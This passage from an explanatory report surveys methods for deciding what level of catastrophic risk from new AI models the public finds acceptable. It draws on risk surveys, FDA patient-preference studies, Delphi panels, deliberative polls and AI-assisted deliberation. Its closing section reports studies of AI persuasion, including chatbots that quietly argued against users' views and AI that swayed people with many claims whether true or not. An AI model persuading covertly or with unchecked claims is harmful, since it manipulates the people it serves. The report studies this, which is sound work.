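| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 0.7 | 44.5 |
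| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |

In 1978, participants called the risk too high in half of their judgements and acceptable in 40%. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, although the correlation was modest (0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits). This gave some support to Starr's idea that people tolerate more danger from more useful things.

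The 2013 study did not reproduce that link, as there was no significant correlation between an activity's benefit and the risk people found acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited the participants online, and the 75 with usable answers called the risk too high in only 26% of their judgements. They ranked the activities by danger in much the same order as the 1978 group had, with a correlation of 0.83. People's sense of which things are dangerous seems fairly stable, and much more so than their answers about how much danger to accept. The two samples differed in politics and background, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the passage of time.

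Some of the results are also hard to believe. Few people can really think that skiing must become twelve times safer while handguns and smoking are fine as they are. This may be partly because the instructions linked unacceptable risks to "serious action, such as legislation", so participants who opposed gun control may have called handguns acceptable. Participants were warned at the start that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", which seems fair.

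Even a sensible answer would be hard to use. The 6.3 for motor vehicles is a score relative to the least risky activity, but a safety framework needs a probability. The adjustment factor is more useful, because a regulator can divide the current death rate on the roads by eight to get an acceptable rate, but a new AI model has no known death rate to divide.

### Raising the risk until the person refuses

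The threshold technique gives a probability directly. The researcher describes a benefit, keeps it fixed, and varies the risk until the respondent changes their mind.

*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* describes a typical procedure. Relatives of people with the disease imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. A year of treatment would cut that chance to 20%, but it carried three kinds of risk. Each person first chose between no treatment and the treatment with its risks at starting levels. If they chose the treatment, the researchers raised one risk, keeping the other two constant, until they refused it. If they refused at first, the researchers lowered that risk until they accepted. Someone who accepts a 2% risk and refuses 3% has a maximum acceptable risk between the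 two, and smaller steps would locate it more precisely.

The method suits small groups. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, the plan for a study of the rare blood disorder haemophilia, uses it partly because fewer than 100 participants may be enough. The method has also influenced a decision by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared a home dialysis machine for patients to use without a caregiver present. According to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, the manufacturer's evidence included a threshold study of 142 patients, who accepted the extra danger in exchange for easier access to treatment. Innolitics, which publishes FDA device records, lists the two dangers as death and a needle coming loose.

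A researcher can also ask different people about different levels of risk. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people, who judged different frequencies of traffic accidents, some for self-driving cars and others for cars with human drivers. The researchers fitted curves to the share of people who accepted each level of risk, then compared the two kinds of car at the same rate of acceptance. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the risk to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than today's for it to be broadly acceptable. A company could quote either figure as what the public wants, so whoever commissions such a study should decide beforehand which standard counts.

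### Inferring the limit from choices

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between options that differ in several ways at once, as most real choices do. *Guidance or Misdirection?* describes one in which heart failure patients chose between two implantable devices and no device, without having to state the highest risk they would accept. The devices differed in how much they improved physical functioning, in the chance of dying within 30 days (from 0% to 15%), in the chance of complications in hospital (from 0% to 40%), and in whether doctors could adjust them remotely.

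The analyst assumes that each feature adds to or subtracts from an option's utility, a number for how attractive it is, and that people usually choose the option with the higher total. A computer then finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose the benefit of a device adds 0.6 to utility, and each extra 0.1 percentage point of fatal risk takes away 0.2. If r is the fatal risk in percentage points, the device's utility compared with no device is:

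V = 0.6 − 0.2 × (r / 0.1) = 0.6 − 2r

This reaches zero when r is 0.3, so the maximum acceptable risk is 0.3 percentage points, or 3 in 1,000.

The word "maximum" can mislead, because the calculated limit is the risk at which respondents split evenly, and many of them would accept more. The usual model, called a logit, treats choices as partly random and puts the chance of choosing the device at 1 / (1 + e^(−V)). With the weights above, about 60% of people would choose the device at a risk of 0.1 percentage points, 50% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.5. More elaborate models let the weights vary from person to person and show how much tolerances differ.

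The example also assumes that every extra 0.1 point of risk lowers utility by the same amount. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* relaxes this assumption with data from 419 people who chose between heart failure devices, estimating a separate weight for each level of risk and joining the levels with straight lines. It also deals with a more serious problem: a device can carry several risks at once. In the example, a 0.3-point risk of death cancels the whole benefit. If the device could also cause severe bleeding, and that lowered utility by 0.2, only 0.4 of utility would be left, and the highest risk of death a patient would accept would fall to 0.2 points. Anyone who measured a separate limit for each risk, and then allowed a device to reach all of them, would approve a device that patients would refuse. An AI developer with one limit for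 biological weapons and another for cyberattacks could make the same mistake.

Discrete choice experiments usually need many respondents, because each answer gives little information. Swing weighting collects more from each person. The organiser describes an option with every feature at its worst level and asks which feature the respondent would most like to change to its best. That change gets a score of 100, and the respondent scores the other changes against it. Suppose a panellist gives 100 to cutting a fatal risk from 0.5 percentage points to zero, and 60 to gaining the benefit. The benefit is then worth 60% of that cut, so, assuming again that each part of the cut is worth the same, the maximum acceptable risk is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 percentage points. The scores apply only to the ranges the panellist was shown. If the worst risk were 0.25 percentage points instead, removing it should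 be worth half as much, and the organiser has to check that panellists' scores reflect this.

Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks*, list fourteen methods, including all of those above except Starr's, and conclude that no formula can pick the right one. The choice matters because different methods can give different results. Putnam Associates, a consultancy, cites two comparisons. In 2016 van Dijk and colleagues gave people facing a surgical decision both a discrete choice experiment and best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst items from a set. The two methods ranked the features similarly but implied different tolerances for risk. In 2023 Whichello and colleagues found that discrete choice and swing weighting differed in how much importance they gave to each feature. An organiser with the resources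 should use two methods and report a range if the answers differ.

### How the FDA used a survey about obesity

The FDA has tested these methods on a real decision. Its researchers and their colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment with 540 American adults who had a body mass index of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity, and published the results in January 2015. Respondents compared weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features.

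The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept for a given risk of death from a device, or the highest risk of death they would tolerate for a given weight loss. For a risk of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of total body weight and keep it off for five years. More cautious patients would want a larger benefit.

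That month the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. The FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, describes a trial in which doctors assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham one. After a year, people with the working device had lost 24.4% of their excess weight, and those with the sham had lost 15.9%. The 8.5-point difference fell short of the trial's goal of showing an advantage of at least 10 points. The device also missed its other main target for effectiveness, but it met the safety target, with serious problems linked to the device or its implantation in 3.7% of patients.

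Most members of an FDA advisory panel still thought the benefits outweighed the risks. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the agency based its approval on the panel's advice, the trial results and the patient survey, which found a group of patients willing to accept the risks of such a device. Nobody outside the agency knows how much the survey influenced the decision, as RTI International, the research institute that worked on the survey, acknowledges in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*.

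The survey alone did not settle the matter. The trial's averages imply that people with the working device lost between 9% and 10% of their total body weight in a year, but people with the sham device lost about 6%, so the implant itself contributed around 3%. The survey asked about a 10% loss lasting five years. Nobody died in the trial, but only 157 people received the working device. Even if the true death rate were 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% in the example, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no deaths in a group that size. A panel's tolerance for risk is of limited use if the estimate it is compared with is this uncertain.

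The FDA could also rely on patients being able to refuse a device. Patients vary widely in how much risk they will accept, and as Ho and colleagues point out, a regulator can approve a device for only those who think the benefit is worth the risk. But if a released AI model makes a biological attack more likely, everyone faces the extra risk, including those who would have refused it. The organisers of an AI panel therefore have to find some way of combining all the answers, because they can't report the tolerance of the boldest members and let others opt out.

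In March 2026 the FDA replaced its earlier guidance with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), which extends the use of patient preference surveys from approval decisions to the whole life of a device. Companies do not have to submit these surveys, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that there are still few recorded cases in which the FDA relied on one.

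### Can the answers be trusted?

Experimenters can test stated preferences by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the answers change too. They often do.

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another group saw the same programmes described by how many people would die, and only 22% chose the first, under which 400 people would certainly die. People may likewise accept more risk if an organiser describes an AI release as 99.99% safe than if the organiser describes a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

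One remedy is to show people both descriptions. The political scientist James Druckman tried this in 2001 with a version of the disease problem, and the answers fell between those of the groups that had seen only one description. This stops an organiser from using the wording to choose the result, although nobody can show that the middle answer is the true one. Organisers can also give each description to half the panel and publish the difference between the answers, so that readers know how much the wording matters.

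People can also ignore the size of what they are valuing. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Each group had probably pictured much the same thing, perhaps a single bird covered in oil. A panellist might likewise set the same limit for an attack that kills ten thousand people as for one that kills ten million, because both bring the same scene to mind.

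People who see all the sizes side by side usually give larger answers for larger harms. This improves the comparisons between harms more than the level of the answers, because a respondent who has just given a limit for ten thousand deaths may adjust it for ten million mainly to look consistent. Discrete choice experiments are partly protected because respondents see different sizes throughout, but the organiser can't learn from them how people would react to a size that never appeared. In its new guidance, the FDA does not generally accept extrapolation beyond the levels in a study.

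That rule is a problem for AI, where the relevant probabilities may be far smaller than any used in medical surveys. The heart failure patients considered chances of death of up to 15%, while an AI panel might have to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million. In a 2001 study by Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman, people who read about different chemical plants, whose chances of a deadly accident ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, had trouble judging that one was safer than another. They did better with rich context, such as descriptions of other accidents placed along the scale of probability.

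Pictures can help as well. In another 2001 study, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying. When risks are this small, the amount should be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction. People who saw the risks on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by ten, or as an array of 25,000 dots, passed this test. People who saw an ordinary linear scale, or no picture, failed it. An organiser therefore needs to test the particular aid, and even 25,000 dots are too few to show a risk of one in a million.

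Polls from 2023 show how much the format of an answer can matter. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults to rate on a verbal scale how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". In June, it asked 2,407 people for the percentage chance of this happening by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%. Taken alone, these figures would make the public look alarmed, but the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would have said exactly zero.

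If opinions had not changed in two months, and they probably had not changed much, at least 16% of the public would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also given it a chance of 15% or more, since the two groups, 66% and 50%, add up to 116%. Perhaps some people use percentages loosely, or find it odd to type 0.01 into a box. Rethink Priorities warned that its respondents might not fully understand what the probabilities implied, and recommended showing the whole distribution instead of a single average. The poll asked for a forecast, but a question about acceptable risk would use the same percentages. An organiser could ask panellists to answer in both words and numbers, then query any answers that don't match.

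Many people have no view about an acceptable probability of catastrophe until somebody asks, so they form one during the interview from whatever information is in front of them. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed a similar effect in 2003 with the prices of products such as wine and computer accessories. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay it, and then gave the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. The students still offered more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one, so their answers were sensible relative to each other, even though the overall level depended partly on an arbitrary number.

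The threshold technique is open to the same effect, because the researcher's starting level of risk may act as an anchor. If respondents start at different levels, the researcher can measure the anchor's effect and average it out, but still won't know which starting level gave the truest answer. Letting people practise looks more promising. In 2008 Ian Bateman and colleagues reported that people's answers to repeated questions about what they would pay became more consistent, and that starting values lost their influence. People can also form their views through group discussion, but this has its own problems.

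Some people refuse to accept any risk, whatever the benefit offered. In a discrete choice experiment they always choose the option without risk, and in a threshold study they turn down the smallest risk on offer. If researchers drop these people as uncooperative, they will overestimate how much risk the group accepts. But recording their limit as zero may mean treating a protest against the question, or a misunderstanding of it, as a considered view.

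In a 2000 study by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, many people who said they would never trade a value away changed their minds when the harm was small or unlikely enough, or when the researchers asked them to think of cases in which the benefit might justify it. So some refusals are first reactions, but others persist after such questioning and may come from the objection to endangering people without their consent. For these, the organiser can ask for reasons, report how many people refused, and give the group's limit both with and without those people's answers.

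Everyone else's reasons are useful too. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans about using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. They collected ratings and also had people describe the risks and benefits they saw and how they weighed them, because a rating of how risky something seems does not show what worries people. Low tolerance calls for a different safeguard if people fear biased rulings than if they dislike having machines as judges.

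### Deriving the limit from an economic model

Economists can avoid these problems by calculating how much risk an ideal decision-maker would take instead of asking people. To do so, they assume a utility function, a formula for how much welfare people get from each level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2026; first appeared in 2025) use this method in *The Economics of p(doom)* to study AI that could perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Their decision-maker is a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity, and the AI may bring explosive economic growth or human extinction. They ask how much extinction risk the planner would tolerate for the growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk.

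In Growiec and Prettner's main case, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to build the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. That preference reverses only if welfare can grow without limit as people get richer, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

A small calculation, much simpler than their model, shows why the limit on welfare matters so much. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and set the welfare of extinction at zero. Consider two formulas:

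unbounded welfare = 6 + ln(c)

bounded welfare = 7 − 1/c

Bounded and unbounded welfare are both 6 today, and a small pay rise adds almost the same amount to each. But every doubling of consumption adds a constant amount to unbounded welfare, while each doubling adds half as much to bounded welfare as the one before, and bounded welfare never reaches 7. The planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/W, where W is the welfare that AI would bring if it went well.

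| Growth in consumption | Highest acceptable extinction risk, unbounded | Highest acceptable extinction risk, bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 70% | 14% |

Both columns would horrify most people, partly because the calculation leaves out future generations and the option of waiting until the technology is safer. The columns differ only because they use different formulas. Researchers could not tell the two formulas apart using surveys about ordinary pay rises, and nobody has lived through a thousandfold increase in consumption. Preferring one formula therefore requires the kind of extrapolation that the FDA rejects for medical devices.

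A model of this kind is consistent, and everyone can see its assumptions. Its planner's choices do not depend on the wording of a question or on a starting number. But the economist chose the formula, not the people who would bear the risk. The two approaches could be combined by having panellists look at what each formula implies before anyone relies on it. A panellist who will not accept a 54% chance of extinction in return for a thousandfold rise in consumption has a reason to reject the unbounded formula, or the whole idea of settling the matter by adding up welfare.

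## What does discussion change?

Surveys and threshold interviews question people one at a time, so anyone without a view has to form one alone. Discussion can supply facts and arguments that person lacked, but it can also let a confident speaker sway the group. Which happens depends a good deal on how the organisers set up the discussion.

### Discussion on paper

In a Delphi study, the panellists never meet. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. The organiser sends each panellist a questionnaire, which they answer privately, giving their reasons. Everyone then receives a summary, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons without names. Panellists answer again, and those far from the median explain why. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or the panel has completed the planned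 number, and the last median usually serves as the result. The study of AI risks by 272 experts followed this pattern.

Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest initial estimate was 100 times the lowest. After five questionnaires, the highest was only two or three times the lowest.

When panellists' answers to a factual question converge, it is often a good sign. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. A risk tolerance cannot be tested for accuracy in this way, so an organiser cannot tell from the numbers alone whether panellists moved because of an argument or because they disliked standing out. In a 1975 experiment, Scheibe,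 Skutsch and Schofer gave panellists a false summary of the group's answers, and the panellists moved towards it. Organisers can at least ask panellists why they changed their answers, and separate those who cite a reason from those who cite the group's median.

The policy Delphi avoids this pressure by not seeking agreement. Murray Turoff, who proposed it in 1970, wanted a panel to produce the strongest opposing views on a policy question. He recruited informed advocates for the different sides, who proposed options, rated each one for desirability, feasibility and importance, and said how confident they were in the arguments. His scales had no neutral point, so panellists had to lean one way or the other. In later rounds the organiser finds the options panellists disagree on most, collects the arguments on each side, and asks everyone to rate those arguments.

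The result shows where panellists disagree and whether they differ over facts or values. For example, two panellists may both think a one-in-a-million limit is desirable, while only one thinks a company could ever show that it had met the limit. Turoff saw the method as a way to analyse an issue for decision-makers, who would still have to decide.

### Meeting face to face

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 and ran the first one in Manchester in 1994, on crime. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants receive briefing papers that advocates of different positions have checked for balance. They talk in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions, and put them to rival experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again in private, and the group never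 votes on a joint recommendation. Many organisers also survey a comparison group that stays at home.

A citizens' assembly usually takes longer and does end with recommendations. Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends in 2020, began with invitations to 30,000 households. The organisers chose 108 members from those who replied, using a lottery designed to make the group resemble the country in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change. They included concern because people who already care about a subject are more likely to volunteer. Members of an assembly hear from experts and campaigners and question them, then discuss the options in small groups with facilitators. They then vote, usually by secret ballot, and publish a report with their reasons and the size of each majority.

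An assembly on AI would need the same check on attitudes, since a lottery among volunteers could easily select mostly people who are enthusiastic or alarmed about AI. Organisers would also have to decide what counts as balanced evidence when experts' estimates of the probability of disaster differ by large factors.

### Giving three groups different jobs

In 1993, Ortwin Renn, Thomas Webler and colleagues published a procedure they had tried on West German energy policy, which divides the work between stakeholders, experts and citizens. Stakeholder groups such as companies, unions and environmentalists first say what matters to them, and the organisers turn the answers into a list of criteria that every group accepts as complete. Experts then estimate how each policy option would perform on each criterion. Renn and colleagues used a group Delphi, in which experts meet and those with unusual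 estimates defend them. Finally, citizens chosen at random spend several days hearing from experts and stakeholders, and decide how much weight each criterion deserves.

Suppose a panel compares three ways of handling a new AI model, and the experts score each from 0 to 100 on two criteria.

| Option | Safety from misuse | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 20 | 100 |
| Release to vetted users | 80 | 50 |
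| Hold back | 100 | 0 |

If citizens give safety a weight w and benefit the rest, the options score:

release to everyone = 100 − 80w

release to vetted users = 50 + 30w

hold back = 100w

General release scores highest when w is below about 0.45, holding back when it is above about 0.71, and vetted release in between. The experts judge how likely an attack is, and the citizens judge how bad one would be compared with a lost medicine. As with swing weighting, the weights make sense only if the citizens know what real difference lies between 0 and 100 on each scale.

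In this procedure, stakeholders name the criteria, experts score the options against them, and citizens decide how much weight each criterion gets. This fits the division between factual forecasts and normative judgements well, but it relies on experts being able to score the options. If they put the safety of general release anywhere between 5 and 60, the citizens' weights may not determine which option ranks highest. Stakeholders can also shape the outcome by leaving out a criterion. If none of them mentions harm to future generations, the citizens will never be asked to weigh it, so citizens need the right to add criteria.

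### How far opinions move

In Manchester, 301 people took part in Fishkin's first deliberative poll. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38% over the weekend. In Texas, electricity companies ran eight polls between 1996 and 1998 on how to meet future demand, and the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

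Not all of the change in participants' views comes from the formal discussion. They also read briefing papers, talk about the subject at home before the event and listen to experts. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, and reported in 2003 that members' views changed more while they were gathering information than during the formal discussion afterwards.

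Cynthia Farrar and colleagues isolated the effect of the formal sessions in a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two subjects, expanding the airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half were randomly assigned to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue sharing first, and everyone answered a survey between the two discussions. The formal sessions had only a slight effect on views about the airport, a long-running local argument, and a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about.

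As with revenue sharing, most people probably haven't made up their minds about acceptable AI risk. A panel's answers could therefore move a long way in a weekend, and the choice of speakers and briefing papers would matter more than on a subject where opinions were already settled.

Discussion may also bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, even if they still disagree. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The three options in the table can be ordered from most to least permissive as general release, vetted release and holding back. If preferences are single-peaked on that line, someone who prefers general release ranks holding back last, and nobody ranks vetted release last. When everyone's rankings fit one such line,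 majority votes between pairs of options cannot form a cycle in which every option loses to another, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from several deliberative polls to calculate the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, before and after deliberation. The share rose, and rose more on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have learned more. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

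On a question of values, an organiser can reasonably hope for little more than panellists agreeing that a choice is, say, a trade-off between safety and access, while still wanting different points on that scale. But a shared scale can also exclude some coherent views. Someone might rank vetted release last because it gives a powerful tool to a privileged few, and that objection isn't about how much safety to trade for access. If the briefing papers present the issue only as more or less caution, the panel's views may look more orderly because nobody raised that objection.

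### When groups become more extreme

In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, gave people dilemmas such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. For each one, they chose the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option, which is much the same as stating a maximum acceptable risk. Stoner then had them discuss the dilemmas in groups and agree on an answer. The groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had on average. Later researchers found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious. Groups usually move further in the direction their members already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation.

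In a study published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested how discussion changes political opinions in Colorado. They recruited 63 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened them to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. Participants gave their opinions privately on a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They then discussed each issue in small groups from their own city, tried to reach a group verdict, and gave their private opinions again. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more similar, while the gap between the two cities grew.

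Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, partly because most of the new arguments each member hears point that way. People also like to be seen as slightly ahead of the group on whatever it values, so they adjust their positions once they learn where the others stand. If an AI company convened a panel of its own engineers, or a campaign group convened its supporters, the group's answer would probably be stronger than its members' average view beforehand.

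Even a varied group can shift if arguments in one direction are easier to make. Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries that decided how much a company should pay as punishment for wrongdoing. The jury's award was usually higher than the median juror had wanted before discussion, and in 27% of juries it was at least as high as the most any juror had wanted. The researchers suggested that jurors who favored a larger award had an advantage in the argument. Something similar may happen on a panel that has to name an acceptable probability of harm. A member who wants one in a million can ask a member who suggested one in 100,000 why they would accept ten times as many deaths. The reply, that the benefits are worth it, is harder to say aloud.

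### Which features seem to matter

Unlike the Colorado groups, deliberative polls draw participants from across the political range, give them briefing papers that cover both sides, use moderators to stop anyone from dominating, and do not require agreement on a verdict. Comparing the two does not show which of these differences prevents polarisation.

Two experiments in Finland tested whether like-minded people polarise when they discuss an issue with one another. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put people into like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration, and gave every group briefing material, moderators and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not polarise, and opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund then had like-minded groups discuss the status of the Swedish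 language in Finland, some with a moderator and rules and others freely. The groups that talked freely polarised, while the moderated groups polarised less or not at all.

On this evidence, good procedure can partly offset a one-sided membership. Relying on this would be unwise, because both experiments took place in one country and moderators can only draw out arguments that appear in the briefing papers or that somebody in the room has thought of. Private final answers also help, because they let people keep a view that did not prevail in the discussion.

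### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the audience's answers to the same survey before and after the event. The average estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if development continues largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it.

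That change is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of what a representative panel would conclude. Only 89 of about 180 people in the audience could be matched across the two surveys, and they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the event was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a conclusion may also feel some pressure to say they agree, even in an anonymous survey. The speaker and the moderator analyzed the results themselves, and they list most of these limits.

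The effect also varied with how familiar listeners already were with the arguments. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about them before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The first group may have learned something the experts already knew, or may have been less able to spot weak arguments. A deliberative poll with an opposing speaker and a comparison group would help distinguish these explanations.

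### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are expensive, and only a small number of people can talk to one another properly. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to get round both problems, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions would agree.

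About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions for a final ranking. The round takes about 15 minutes, and members never talk to each other directly.

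In one trial, 75 groups each also had a human mediator, a participant who was offered a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator. In another trial, groups preferred revised statements written with access to the criticisms over those written without it.

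Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 points. Across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in all, the gap widened by about eight points on average as members moved towards the same side. The gap did not change in a separate set of groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The machine may not have caused all of this shift, since opinions converged in much the same way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

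Minorities kept their influence over the wording. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority. The team also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on several characteristics. After three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so the machine could turn a shared mistake into a well-written statement.

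A statement can also win support by being vague, which is a problem for anyone setting a risk threshold. Two people whose limits differ by a factor of a thousand could both endorse "companies should keep the risk of catastrophe very low". In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. Volpe argues in a 2025 critique, summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. A risk panel might do better to have the AI draft the best statement of each main position, as in a policy Delphi, and report how many people support each.

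### AI as a delegate

Even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, and several groups have responded by having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, on AI safety policy. The researchers had an agent interview each person and then argue for that person's views with other agents. When the agents drafted policies in ordinary prose, they agreed at the first opportunity, so the researchers made them divide a fixed budget between four priorities. The researchers ran almost 6,000 of these budget discussions for simulated people, varying the agents' instructions. An agent had more influence over the final budget if it wrote longer messages, cooperated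 less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. The underlying model also affected influence, so a person whose agent had a better model or better instructions would have more say than someone with an equal right to be heard.

In a second experiment, 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget. They found the agents more satisfactory and fairer than giving their views to a single AI system, but most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. In that discussion, they talked with four AI agents that played other members of the public, so the study did not compare agents with a real assembly.

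Agents also seem to agree more readily than people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with an agent that started from that person's answer. The agent groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, depending on the model's settings and the scoring method. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. The gap could be larger or smaller on a question of values such as risk tolerance, which, unlike the puzzle, has no right answer. Either way, consensus among agents is poor evidence that the people they represent would agree.

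### AI as a persuader

An AI system that can explain both sides of a question to a panel can also push the panel towards one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. On British policy issues, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for a children's charity.

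The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching. The number of claims predicted how far participants' views moved, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were accurate.

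Other evidence is more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot make people sit through an argument in ordinary life.

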